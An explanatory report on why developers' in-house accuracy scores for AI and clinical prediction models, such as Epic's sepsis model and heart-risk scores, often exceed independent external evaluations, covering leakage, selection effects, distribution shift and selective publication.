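# Gaps between developers' own accuracy tests and independent evaluation of AI systems

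## What counts as a developer's test, and what as an independent one?

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reported a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three outside studies covering 922,754 patients.

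Developers routinely test the AI systems they build and publish the scores. Buyers read these scores as forecasts of how the systems will perform in their own factories or hospitals. Other people sometimes check the forecasts by testing the systems themselves, and they often get lower scores. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and most of its vocabulary comes from them. The problem now also arises with systems that detect failing machinery by sound, the language models behind chatbots, and the tests for dangerous behaviour that AI companies run on their own models.

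The tester and the data can each change between a developer's score and somebody else's. People often confuse these two changes, partly because "validation" can refer to nearly every kind of test. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues complain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) that researchers use the word inconsistently, and that calling a model "validated" because someone once did a validation study is arguably misleading.

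### The data

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples, called the training data (or development data in medical papers). Scoring the model on those same examples gives its apparent performance, which is usually too good because the formula has also fitted chance patterns in them. Ramspek, Jager and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example. If half the patients who developed kidney failure happened to be wearing red socks, a model that follows its data too closely may treat sock colour as a risk factor. Collins and colleagues tested a similar problem using real records from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They fitted models to small samples, using four genuine predictors of death and ten variables of random noise. The apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared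 with 0.815 when all the data were used.

In a held-out test, the developer sets some data aside before training, does not use it to build or choose the model, and scores the finished model on it. Developers commonly train on data from two thirds of the patients and test on the remaining third.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the same data. In the ten-fold version, the developer divides the data into ten parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. The reported score is the average of the ten results. Because the final model is usually trained on all the data, this average measures the performance of ten temporary models built by the same method. Bootstrapping also evaluates the method. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with some patients appearing more than once and others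 not at all, builds a model on it, and scores that model on both the new sample and the original data. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the apparent score overstates performance. After a few hundred repeats, the developer subtracts the average difference from the apparent score.

All of these are internal validation, meaning that the test data come from the same source as the training data. Internal validation can produce very high scores. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models that predict sudden kidney damage, lists one by Kim and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.993 but had not been tested on outside data. The reviewers advise caution about it. Developers sometimes describe the two halves of a random split as "independent" datasets, which Collins and colleagues call a misnomer. No patient appears in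 both halves, but both come from the same source.

Temporal validation tests a model on data from the same place but a different period. *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model* describes a model built from 7,864 cases at one referral hospital between 2002 and 2021 and tested on 4,441 cases at the same hospital between 2022 and 2025. The paper's title uses the word "external", while Ramspek and colleagues place temporal validation midway between internal and external. The choice of label is a matter of preference, and it is more useful to know what was new in the test. Here the years were new, but the equipment, protocols and local population were still the hospital's own.

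External validation means testing on data from a different source than the development data, whoever runs the test. The new data may come from another hospital or country (geographical validation), or from a different kind of patient, such as children for a model built on adults (domain validation). *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* states that the more the new patients differ from the development patients, the stronger the test. A validation group that closely resembles the development group can show only that the result is reproducible. Some authors present this resemblance as an advantage, but Ramspek and colleagues think it is often a disadvantage.

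The same idea applies to machines and software. New conditions are any machines, sites, people, periods or uses absent from the data used to build the system. A fault detector, for example, might be tested on a different make of bearing, and a language model on questions written after its training ended.

Developers can test under new conditions too. The team behind ISARIC 4C, a model that estimates which covid-19 patients will deteriorate, had records of 74,944 people from nine regions of the United Kingdom. They built the model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and rotated. According to Collins and colleagues, the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 wherever they tested. (The model itself learned from all nine regions, so strictly these scores belong to its eight-region stand-ins.)

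### The tester

An in-house test is one that the people or company behind a system run. An independent evaluation is a test or review by people who did not build the system and do not answer to its developer. Both definitions apply regardless of the data used.

Ramspek and colleagues would ideally leave external validation to different researchers in a separate study, because a team that sees a poor result on outside data may be tempted to tune the model until the result improves. Many prominent medical journals, however, require an external validation in the paper that introduces a model. Collins and colleagues consider that requirement outdated. They think it encourages teams to use whatever outside data are convenient, or to present a split of their own data as external. They would have the developers use all their data to build the model, with a sound internal validation, and have independent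 investigators test it later if possible.

Studies of prediction models rarely use outside data of any sort. A simple PubMed search by Ramspek and colleagues returned 84,032 such studies, and only 4,309 (about 5%) mentioned external validation in the title or abstract.

Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of test.

| | Same source as the training data | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer tests** | Kim and colleagues score their kidney model by internal validation (AUROC 0.993) | The ISARIC 4C team tests on each UK region in turn, after training on the other eight |
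| **Someone independent tests** | An outside laboratory reruns a fault detector on recordings that its maker held back from the maker's own test rig | Collins and Altman test two heart-risk scores, QRISK2 and Framingham, on a new dataset |

The outside laboratory in the table is invented, but a real rerun of this kind has the same limit. It can expose a miscounted score but gives no information about performance on any other machine. A developer who tests at many new hospitals learns a good deal about performance at other hospitals, but still decides what to publish.

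The gap is the developer's score minus the independent score on the same measure. For Epic's sepsis model, it is roughly 0.11 to 0.18. The range is imprecise because Patel and colleagues found only a 95% confidence interval in Epic's documentation, not a single score. Epic's interval also came from three sites, while the outside studies covered eleven. Because most of the hospitals changed along with the testers, the gap alone cannot show how much either change contributed.

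### First, second and third parties

Writers on AI often sort testers by their relationship to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of independence in which first-party evaluation is in-house, second-party evaluation is contracted, and third-party evaluation is independent.

The terms come from product standards, where they mean something else. According to the American standards agency NIST, the first party is generally the supplier, the second the purchaser or user, and the third an independent body. Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in an international engineering vocabulary, likewise covers anyone with a user's interest in the product. Its companion entry, *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), requires independence from both the provider and users' interests.

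The standards and AI usages classify the same tester differently. Standards engineers call a hospital that checks software it has bought a second party, but on the AI usage it looks like a third party, because the developer neither employs nor hires it. A laboratory that an AI company pays to test a model is a second party on the AI usage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) groups anyone acting on a supplier's behalf with the supplier, which would make the same laboratory a first party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third party more loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department.

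It is safer to ask directly whether the tester answers to the developer. For the most advanced AI models, the answer is often unclear. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluators typically gain access because the company invites or pays them, and that either way the company controls the terms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. Those evaluators did not build the models, but the developer decides where they can work, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what the evaluators may publish.

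There is a reason to accept such arrangements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company has inside knowledge of its own systems, but its statements about them are less credible than those of a party without a conflict of interest. Outsiders without that conflict often lack the access they need to judge the risk. The paper uses "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" to mean confirming that a particular claim is true. It uses "audit" to mean a systematic combination of both that draws on information the company does not make public.

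### The measures

A gap between a developer's score and an independent one is meaningful only if both use the same measure, and several measures exist. Suppose engineers run a laboratory machine, called a test rig, with undamaged and damaged parts and make 1,000 vibration recordings, 500 of them with damaged parts. A detector flags 450 of those 500 and raises 25 false alarms on the others.

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the detector flags (450 of 500, or 90%). Specificity is the share of healthy recordings that it leaves unflagged (475 of 500, or 95%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct (450 of 475, or 94.7%). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct (925 of 1,000, or 92.5%).

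Half the recordings on this rig are faulty, a much higher share than would be expected in a working plant. Sensitivity is calculated only from the faulty recordings and specificity only from the healthy ones, so a change in the mix alone affects neither. Positive predictive value falls as faults become rarer. Accuracy also depends on the mix and can mislead badly. If one recording in a hundred is faulty, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

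All four figures also depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each recording a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the chance that the system ranks a random real case above a random non-case. The rig offers 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one faulty and one healthy recording, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the faulty recording has the higher score. The counts above only show that it lies between 0.855 and 0.995. At least 213,750 pairs are in the right order, because the 450 caught faults all score above the 475 healthy recordings that raised no alarm. At least 1,250 pairs are in the wrong order, because the 50 missed faults all score below the 25 false alarms. Medical papers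 also call the AUROC the c statistic. Ramspek and colleagues give the usual reading, in which 0.6 is rather poor, 0.8 good and 0.9 excellent, though Collins and colleagues hold that what counts as good depends on the use.

AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and what then happens. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the recordings to which it gives an 80% chance of a fault will turn out to be faulty. If an engineer halved every probability the detector produced, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a correct prediction of 500 faults would fall to 250. Collins and Altman found miscalibration when they tested the Framingham score, which systematically overestimated the risk for men of all ages.

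An accuracy test counts how often a system's answers match known correct ones. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or is easy to misuse, for instance in cyberattacks. Safety evaluators often have no answer key, and if they fail to bring out a dangerous ability, the model may lack it or they may not have tried hard enough.

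## How can a careful in-house test overstate accuracy?

A developer can set test data aside, never train on them, score the answers correctly, and still publish an accuracy figure that independent tests don't match. Sometimes the way the developer chose the model or prepared the data inflated the score, which an outsider could discover from the same files. Other times the score is accurate for the developer's laboratory but not for the customer's plant, so repeating the test on the same files would only confirm it.

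### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest. On average, that score overstates the model's accuracy, even if nobody made a mistake.

Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 200 questions, and each model would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.0283, or about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will overstate that model's accuracy by about 5 points (1.87 × 2.83 = 5.3). The model scores roughly 85% on this test but would score about 80% on 200 new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes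 four times as many.

The 5-point figure assumes that the models' errors are independent. But all 20 models answer the same 200 questions, so if the set has many easy ones by chance, every score rises together. Choosing the top scorer therefore overstates accuracy only through the luck that the models do not share. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two classifiers were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their errors had been independent, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. At that correlation, the unshared luck is √(1 − 0.6), or 63%, of what it would be with independent errors, and the winner in the example would look 3.3 points too good.

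Measured inflation is mostly of this size or smaller. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for the top-ranked language models on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from each benchmark and ranked the models again. Each time, they measured how far the top model's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the excess to the benchmark's real size. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest correction for a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the inflation was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the questions secret does not remove this bias, because it comes from chance in which tasks the benchmark includes.

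Roth (2026, *Which Leakage Types Matter?*) compared sound and faulty procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average. Keeping the best of ten random seeds (the numbers that determine the randomness in training) raised it by 0.045, but this effect disappeared at 5,000 rows.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) are less worried in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets and picked the best of 30 settings using either separate data, as textbooks require, or the test set itself. Picking on the test set raised measured accuracy by about 0.1 to 2.8 points, usually less than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned the same way, the ranking hardly changed and the top model stayed the same.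 This is some comfort to a buyer who only wants the best product on the list, provided that all the developers tuned in the same way, but not to one who needs 85% accuracy and will get 80%. Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random, and they accept that a search that learns from earlier results could inflate scores more.

Testing the winner on new questions from the same source would expose the effect of selection, and the developer can do this as well as an outsider can. Changing only the tester would not expose it, because an outsider who reran the winner on the same 200 questions would get 85% again.

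### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model has access during training or testing to information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

Four of these errors come from failing to keep training and test data apart. The most basic is to have no separate test data. Researchers may also process all the data before splitting them, for instance by filling in missing values with averages that include the test cases. They may use the whole dataset to choose the model's inputs, or overlook duplicates, so that the same case appears in both the training and test data.

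A fifth type is an input that the model should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure. (Antibiotic orders raise the same problem in sepsis prediction.)

In the other three types, the test cases do not represent the cases the model is meant to handle. With temporal leakage, the developer tests on data older than some of the training data, so the model has learned from events that came after the ones it predicts. With non-independence, the training and test sets contain related cases, such as two tissue images from one patient or two vibration recordings of one bearing. With sampling bias, the developer tests on an unrepresentative group.

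Kapoor and Narayanan drew on 22 earlier reviews and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had listed 329 papers, also in 17 fields, and their running list of the same name had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The counting rules have evidently changed, since the preprint included all 62 papers from one radiology review and the running list includes 16. None of these totals is a rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered whatever reviews they could find. They consider their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

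Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction, where four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. When they corrected the leaks, which nobody could have caught by reading the papers, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

Some leaks inflate accuracy far more than others. In Roth's experiments, none of nine variants of processing the data before the split raised the AUROC by more than 0.005, although textbooks emphasise this mistake. Letting models memorise cases, for instance through duplicates, added more than 0.07 at the most extreme settings. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a smaller experiment on eight datasets, also found almost no average effect from some kinds of processing. Of its five leaks, global target encoding had the largest effect, at 2.42 points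 of AUROC. In this leak, the developer replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome in that category and includes the test cases in the average. Both experiments used tabular data. Roth leaves open whether the results apply to images and text, or to data with related cases.

An independent tester with access to the code can find many leaks without new data. Testing on cases collected after the developer has finished the model will also expose most of them. The blood pressure drugs are an exception because old records at any other hospital contain the same prescriptions, so the score could hold up there too. It would fall only when doctors used the model on patients who had no diagnosis yet.

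### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Its effects can be hard to distinguish from those of selection. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by the original collection procedure, the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 points. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a shift between the two sets of photographs. Roth reads it as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores, but that is probably wrong. Mania and colleagues, who include Recht, point out that newer models did better than older ones on both sets, although their developers had had more time to adapt to the old set.

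Three things can shift: the inputs, the failure rate, and the relation between inputs and outcome.

A change in the inputs can lower a model's score even if the model has learned nothing false. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an external validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the new data. The new patients came from clinical trials, which often admit people who resemble one another, and similar people are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the mix of patients.

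The fault detector from the test rig can illustrate the effect of a change in the failure rate. In this example, it runs in a plant where 1% of recordings are faulty and keeps exactly the same sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%.

| | Test rig | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty recordings | 500 | 100 |
| Faults flagged | 450 | 90 |
| False alarms | 25 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 94.7% | 15.4% |
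| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |

In the plant, only 90 of 585 alarms are correct, so maintenance staff will investigate five or six false alarms for every correct one. Accuracy still rises because the detector is slightly better at clearing healthy recordings than at catching faulty ones, and the plant has far more healthy ones. To restore the original positive predictive value, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 495 to 5, which requires a specificity of about 99.95%.

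The developer, or a buyer who knows the plant's failure rate, can calculate this in advance without a new test. However, only recordings from the plant can show whether the sensitivity and specificity carry over.

When the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the same inputs no longer indicate the same risk. The EuroSCORE model predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may partly explain the fall in deaths. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, showed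 no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

The patterns a model relies on can also differ between places. One team trained a model to detect hip fractures in X-rays and measured an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-out test. When they compared fracture and non-fracture patients matched for age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched for hospital factors such as the make of scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, little better than chance. The model had apparently relied on signs of how the hospital handled its patients, which might not predict fractures at another hospital.

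A prediction model can even cause a shift by being useful. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and its risk predictions start to look too high.

Data from the new conditions expose changes in the inputs and in their relation to the outcome, whoever collects them.

### Outcomes, exclusions and measures

Testers have to decide what counts as a case before they can score a model. A review of models for delirium found at least ten ways of diagnosing it in 27 studies, and staff checked for it from once to several times a day. The share of patients with delirium varied widely as a result. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. A developer who takes one radiologist's labels as the truth may get a different score from a tester who uses another's.

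Developers can easily raise a score, often without intending to, by leaving out difficult cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. In the rig example, suppose that 60 of the 500 faulty recordings come from parts with very faint damage, and that the detector catches only 20 of these. An engineer might reasonably decide that such parts are not "really" faulty and drop them. Sensitivity then rises from 90% (450 of 500) to 97.7% (430 of 440), although the detector has not changed.

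The choice of measure matters too. In Roth's experiments, changing the measure changed which model ranked first, or reordered others, on 31% of datasets, so a developer who can choose among several measures can often find a flattering one. The measure may also be defective, as with one scoring rule for sensor alarms. Developers can also overstate how precise a score is. Roth checked the margins of error that people usually attach to cross-validation scores and found that those meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 55% of the time.

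A different tester can get a different result from the same data by using other definitions, restoring the excluded cases, and choosing a measure before scoring the model again. This works only if the developer has kept the excluded cases and hands them over.

### Which results reach the public

A company that sells a system gains from a high score. Xu and colleagues note that rankings of language models influence which models organisations buy and where they invest. A company can raise its published score without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model's AUROC averages 0.70 across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. If the company tests it at ten hospitals and publishes the best three results, all of them genuine external validations, their average will be about 0.75.

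Academic researchers are also tempted to select favorable results. Collins and colleagues warn that a developer can keep splitting the data at random until a split gives an acceptable result. Van Calster and colleagues suspect that journals worsen the problem by demanding immediate external validation, since researchers may then report whichever setting gave good results.

By its nature this practice leaves little evidence, but one case is known. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Singh and colleagues documented in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 language model on a public ranking platform before releasing the best. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 27 tries inflate the winner's score less than 27 independent tries would. Yang and Chen calculate that testing the 27 variants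 requires the same extra margin as 5 to 19 independent tries. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how similar the variants were.

Even people who have the variants can misjudge the correlation between them. In one family of models that Yang and Chen studied, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 on the combined score that decides the ranking. That score weighted a large general-knowledge test and a much smaller mathematics test equally. The mathematics test accounted for 91% of the luck in the combined score, and the variants were less alike on it.

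Hidden selection is often a secondary problem, though. On another leaderboard, Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence, even if each developer had tested only one model.

Testing on new data does not prevent selective publication if the developer still decides which results to release. To prevent it, someone else can run the test and publish the results whatever they are, or the developer can announce every test beforehand and report them all.

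### Models that tie on the held-out test

A gap can arise even when a developer hasn't chosen a flattering number. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and they may behave very differently outside that test.

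Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts give the growth rate but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 4.5% in the second. More early case counts would hardly help to choose between them.

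D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, found the same thing in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The fall in the average is distribution shift, while the wider spread between copies is underspecification. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images.

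They also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting values. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. The AUROC also varied more between the ten copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs does not fully explain the increase.

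With underspecification, a good model may be among the candidates, but developers cannot identify it from held-out test results. A different problem arises when the training data contain a misleading pattern that leads every model astray. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. Ink did predict cancer in those photographs, so any model that fitted them as well as possible would have used it.

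A test can expose the problem only under new conditions, no matter who runs it. A good result also applies only to the version tested. If a supplier retrains a model and gets the same held-out score, that does not show the new version will do as well at the customer's site as the old one did.

### Why validation is never finished

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is validated once and for all. Patients, and the ways people measure inputs and outcomes, differ between places and change over time, so a single external validation shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time. They argue that even good results on recent data from tens of varied locations would not guarantee good performance in the next one.

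Although no amount of validation is enough, Van Calster and colleagues still recommend it. They want fewer new models and more tests of the promising ones, with a local check before each installation and monitoring afterwards. Testing at many sites also lets researchers estimate the range of performance to expect at a new site, rather than a single score. Researchers checked one model of covid-19 deaths in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found a pooled AUROC of 0.77. For a new group, the 95% prediction interval ran from 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital considering the model should plan for that whole range. Calibration was even less predictable, and actual deaths in a new group could be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

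| Cause | What it inflates | Which test exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of many candidates | The winner's score on the data used to choose it | New data from the same source, whoever runs the test |
| Leakage between training and test data | Any score measured on those test data | An outsider's check of the code, or data collected after the model is finished |
| Inputs unavailable in real use | Scores on past records, including other sites' records | A trial in live use, or an outsider's check of the inputs |
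| Changed inputs, or a changed relation to the outcome | The developer's score as a forecast for a new site or period; most often its calibration | Data from the new conditions, whoever runs the test |
| Lower failure rate | Positive predictive value | A calculation with the local failure rate |
| Favourable outcome definition, exclusions or measure | Whichever score the developer reports | A different tester, who can often use the same data |
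| Selective publication | The average of the published results | A different tester who publishes every result |
| Underspecification | Confidence that a held-out score applies elsewhere | Data from the new conditions, for each retrained version |

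## How much do scores fall elsewhere, and does it matter who tests?

Any of these causes could reduce a model's accuracy a little or wipe out nearly all of it. To find out how much accuracy models usually lose, researchers have compared the original score of each of a large number of published models with its score on other data. Most of this work is in medicine.

Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, looked for later tests of 127 new models on outside data. They found at least one test for 32 models (25%), but tests by entirely different authors for only 22 (17%). The median AUROC was 0.05 lower in the outside tests than in the original papers. AUROC fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and rose by that much for none.

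A loss of 0.05 is larger than it sounds because a score of 0.50 is no better than chance. A model that drops from 0.80 to 0.75 loses a sixth of its margin over chance, and a weaker model that drops from 0.65 to 0.60 loses a third.

### Heart disease models

Tufts Medical Center keeps a registry of 1,382 prediction models for people who have cardiovascular disease or are at risk of it. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) searched for every published test of these models on patients other than those used to develop them. They found 2,030 tests, including 94 of one version of EuroSCORE, but none for 58% of the models.

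The median AUROC was 0.77 in the development data and 0.73 in the outside tests. Wessler and colleagues express each loss as a share of the original score's margin over chance, and the median loss was 11.1%. Only 1,147 tests had both an original and a new AUROC, and in 352 of those (31%) the new score was as good as the original or better. Their abstract says 81% of the tests scored below the original, which seems to be a miscount that apparently includes tests with no original score.

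Clinicians on the team also graded how closely the new patients resembled the original ones, based on place of recruitment, admission criteria, treatment, period and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related groups, 9.0% for related groups and 17.2% for distantly related ones.

Results vary widely around the averages, even for a single model. The much-tested version of EuroSCORE had AUROCs from 0.48, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 0.90. CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, scored 0.82 in its developers' own test and had a median of 0.65 over 37 outside tests. Its successor, CHA2DS2-VASc, typically did better in outside tests, with a median of 0.66 over 45 tests compared with 0.61 in its developers' own.

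Some of the loss may come from how developers built the models. The Tufts team's report to its funder, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* (2021), graded 556 models on their methods. The 529 models at high risk of bias lost a median of 12% of their margin, compared with 0.9% for those at low risk, but only 20 models were in the low-risk group.

### Wrong models and different patients

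A correct model can score lower simply because the new patients resemble one another more. Suppose that half the patients at a hospital have a 10% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 30% risk, and that a model gives every patient the correct figure. Its AUROC will be 0.66. Now suppose that a clinical trial admits only people with a risk of 15% or 25%, in equal numbers. The model is still correct for every patient, but its AUROC falls to 0.58.

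Statisticians can calculate this effect by assuming that the risks the model predicts for the new patients are all correct, then working out the AUROC that would follow. The difference between the original AUROC and this expected one is due to the mix of patients. Any further drop from the expected AUROC to the observed one means the model's predictions are wrong for the new patients.

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, did this for 104 models from the Tufts registry. They ran 158 tests themselves, using patient records from clinical trials. These are the medians:

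| Tests | Original AUROC | Expected if the model were correct | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Related patients | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Distantly related patients | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Models for heart attack and unstable angina | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half the overall loss to the mix of patients and half to the models being wrong. Subtracting the three overall medians gives the mix of patients a larger share, about two thirds (0.08 of 0.12), but this is only a rough guide because 47 of the 158 tests had no original AUROC. The one-third share given above under distribution shift comes from the same medians and is too low, because that calculation wrongly uses 0.68 as the models' score after correction for the mix of patients.

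In the heart attack group, nearly all the loss came from differences in the mix of patients. The models for people without heart disease did much worse. In *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021) found that these models' median AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63, and that about half the loss came from errors in the models.

Because the new patients all came from trials, these tests probably exaggerate the loss that an ordinary hospital should expect. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) applies the same idea to individual patients. The researchers held out one hospital at a time and scored its patients by their similarity to the development patients. Prediction errors grew with dissimilarity at every hospital. Tests on the matched patients could lead to a different conclusion from the ordinary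 comparison, which had shown a gap at four of the hospitals.

A hospital also needs the predicted risks to be about right. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, the predictions were typically off by about half the average risk. The team also compared following the models with treating everybody or nobody. The results depended on how high a risk led doctors to treat, so a model can be good enough for one decision and harmful for another at the same hospital. When doctors treated anyone with an above-average risk, 8% of the models did worse than the better of those two simple rules. When they treated anyone above half the average risk, 55% did worse.

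### Medical images and intensive care

Most of the Tufts models are fairly simple formulas, but newer models that learn from images or detailed hospital records lose similar amounts of accuracy.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 image-reading models that their developers or other researchers had tested on outside data. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. Scores fell by at least 0.05 for 42 models and at least 0.10 for 21, on measures that run from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues found no features of the studies that predicted the size of the loss. According to the publisher's summary, the results call for caution because the outside datasets were usually smaller and researchers may have left some results unpublished.

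Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six more recent studies that met their criteria. The median AUROC fell by about 0.03. They conclude that specificity falls more than sensitivity, but this depends heavily on one model that detects neck fractures in CT scans. Its specificity fell from 94% to 70% among older trauma patients. Of the other three models with specificity figures, two improved and one fell by one point.

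The evidence for intensive care is better. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn of deterioration. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at a hospital that had not supplied development data. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). About half the models lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. Changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

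Even these outside tests covered few hospitals. Two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, supplied data for 83% of the validated studies, and 43% used no other data. A model developed on one of these databases may perform well on the other and still fail in a European or Chinese hospital.

Most of these reviews compare each model's internal score with its own external score. Others average the internal scores of one set of models and the external scores of another, which can give odd results. *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.72 in internal tests and 0.81 in external ones. The external average is higher because the two averages come from different models. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (2025) reports almost no gap, but its internal average of 0.839 covers 81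 models and its external average of 0.830 covers 13.

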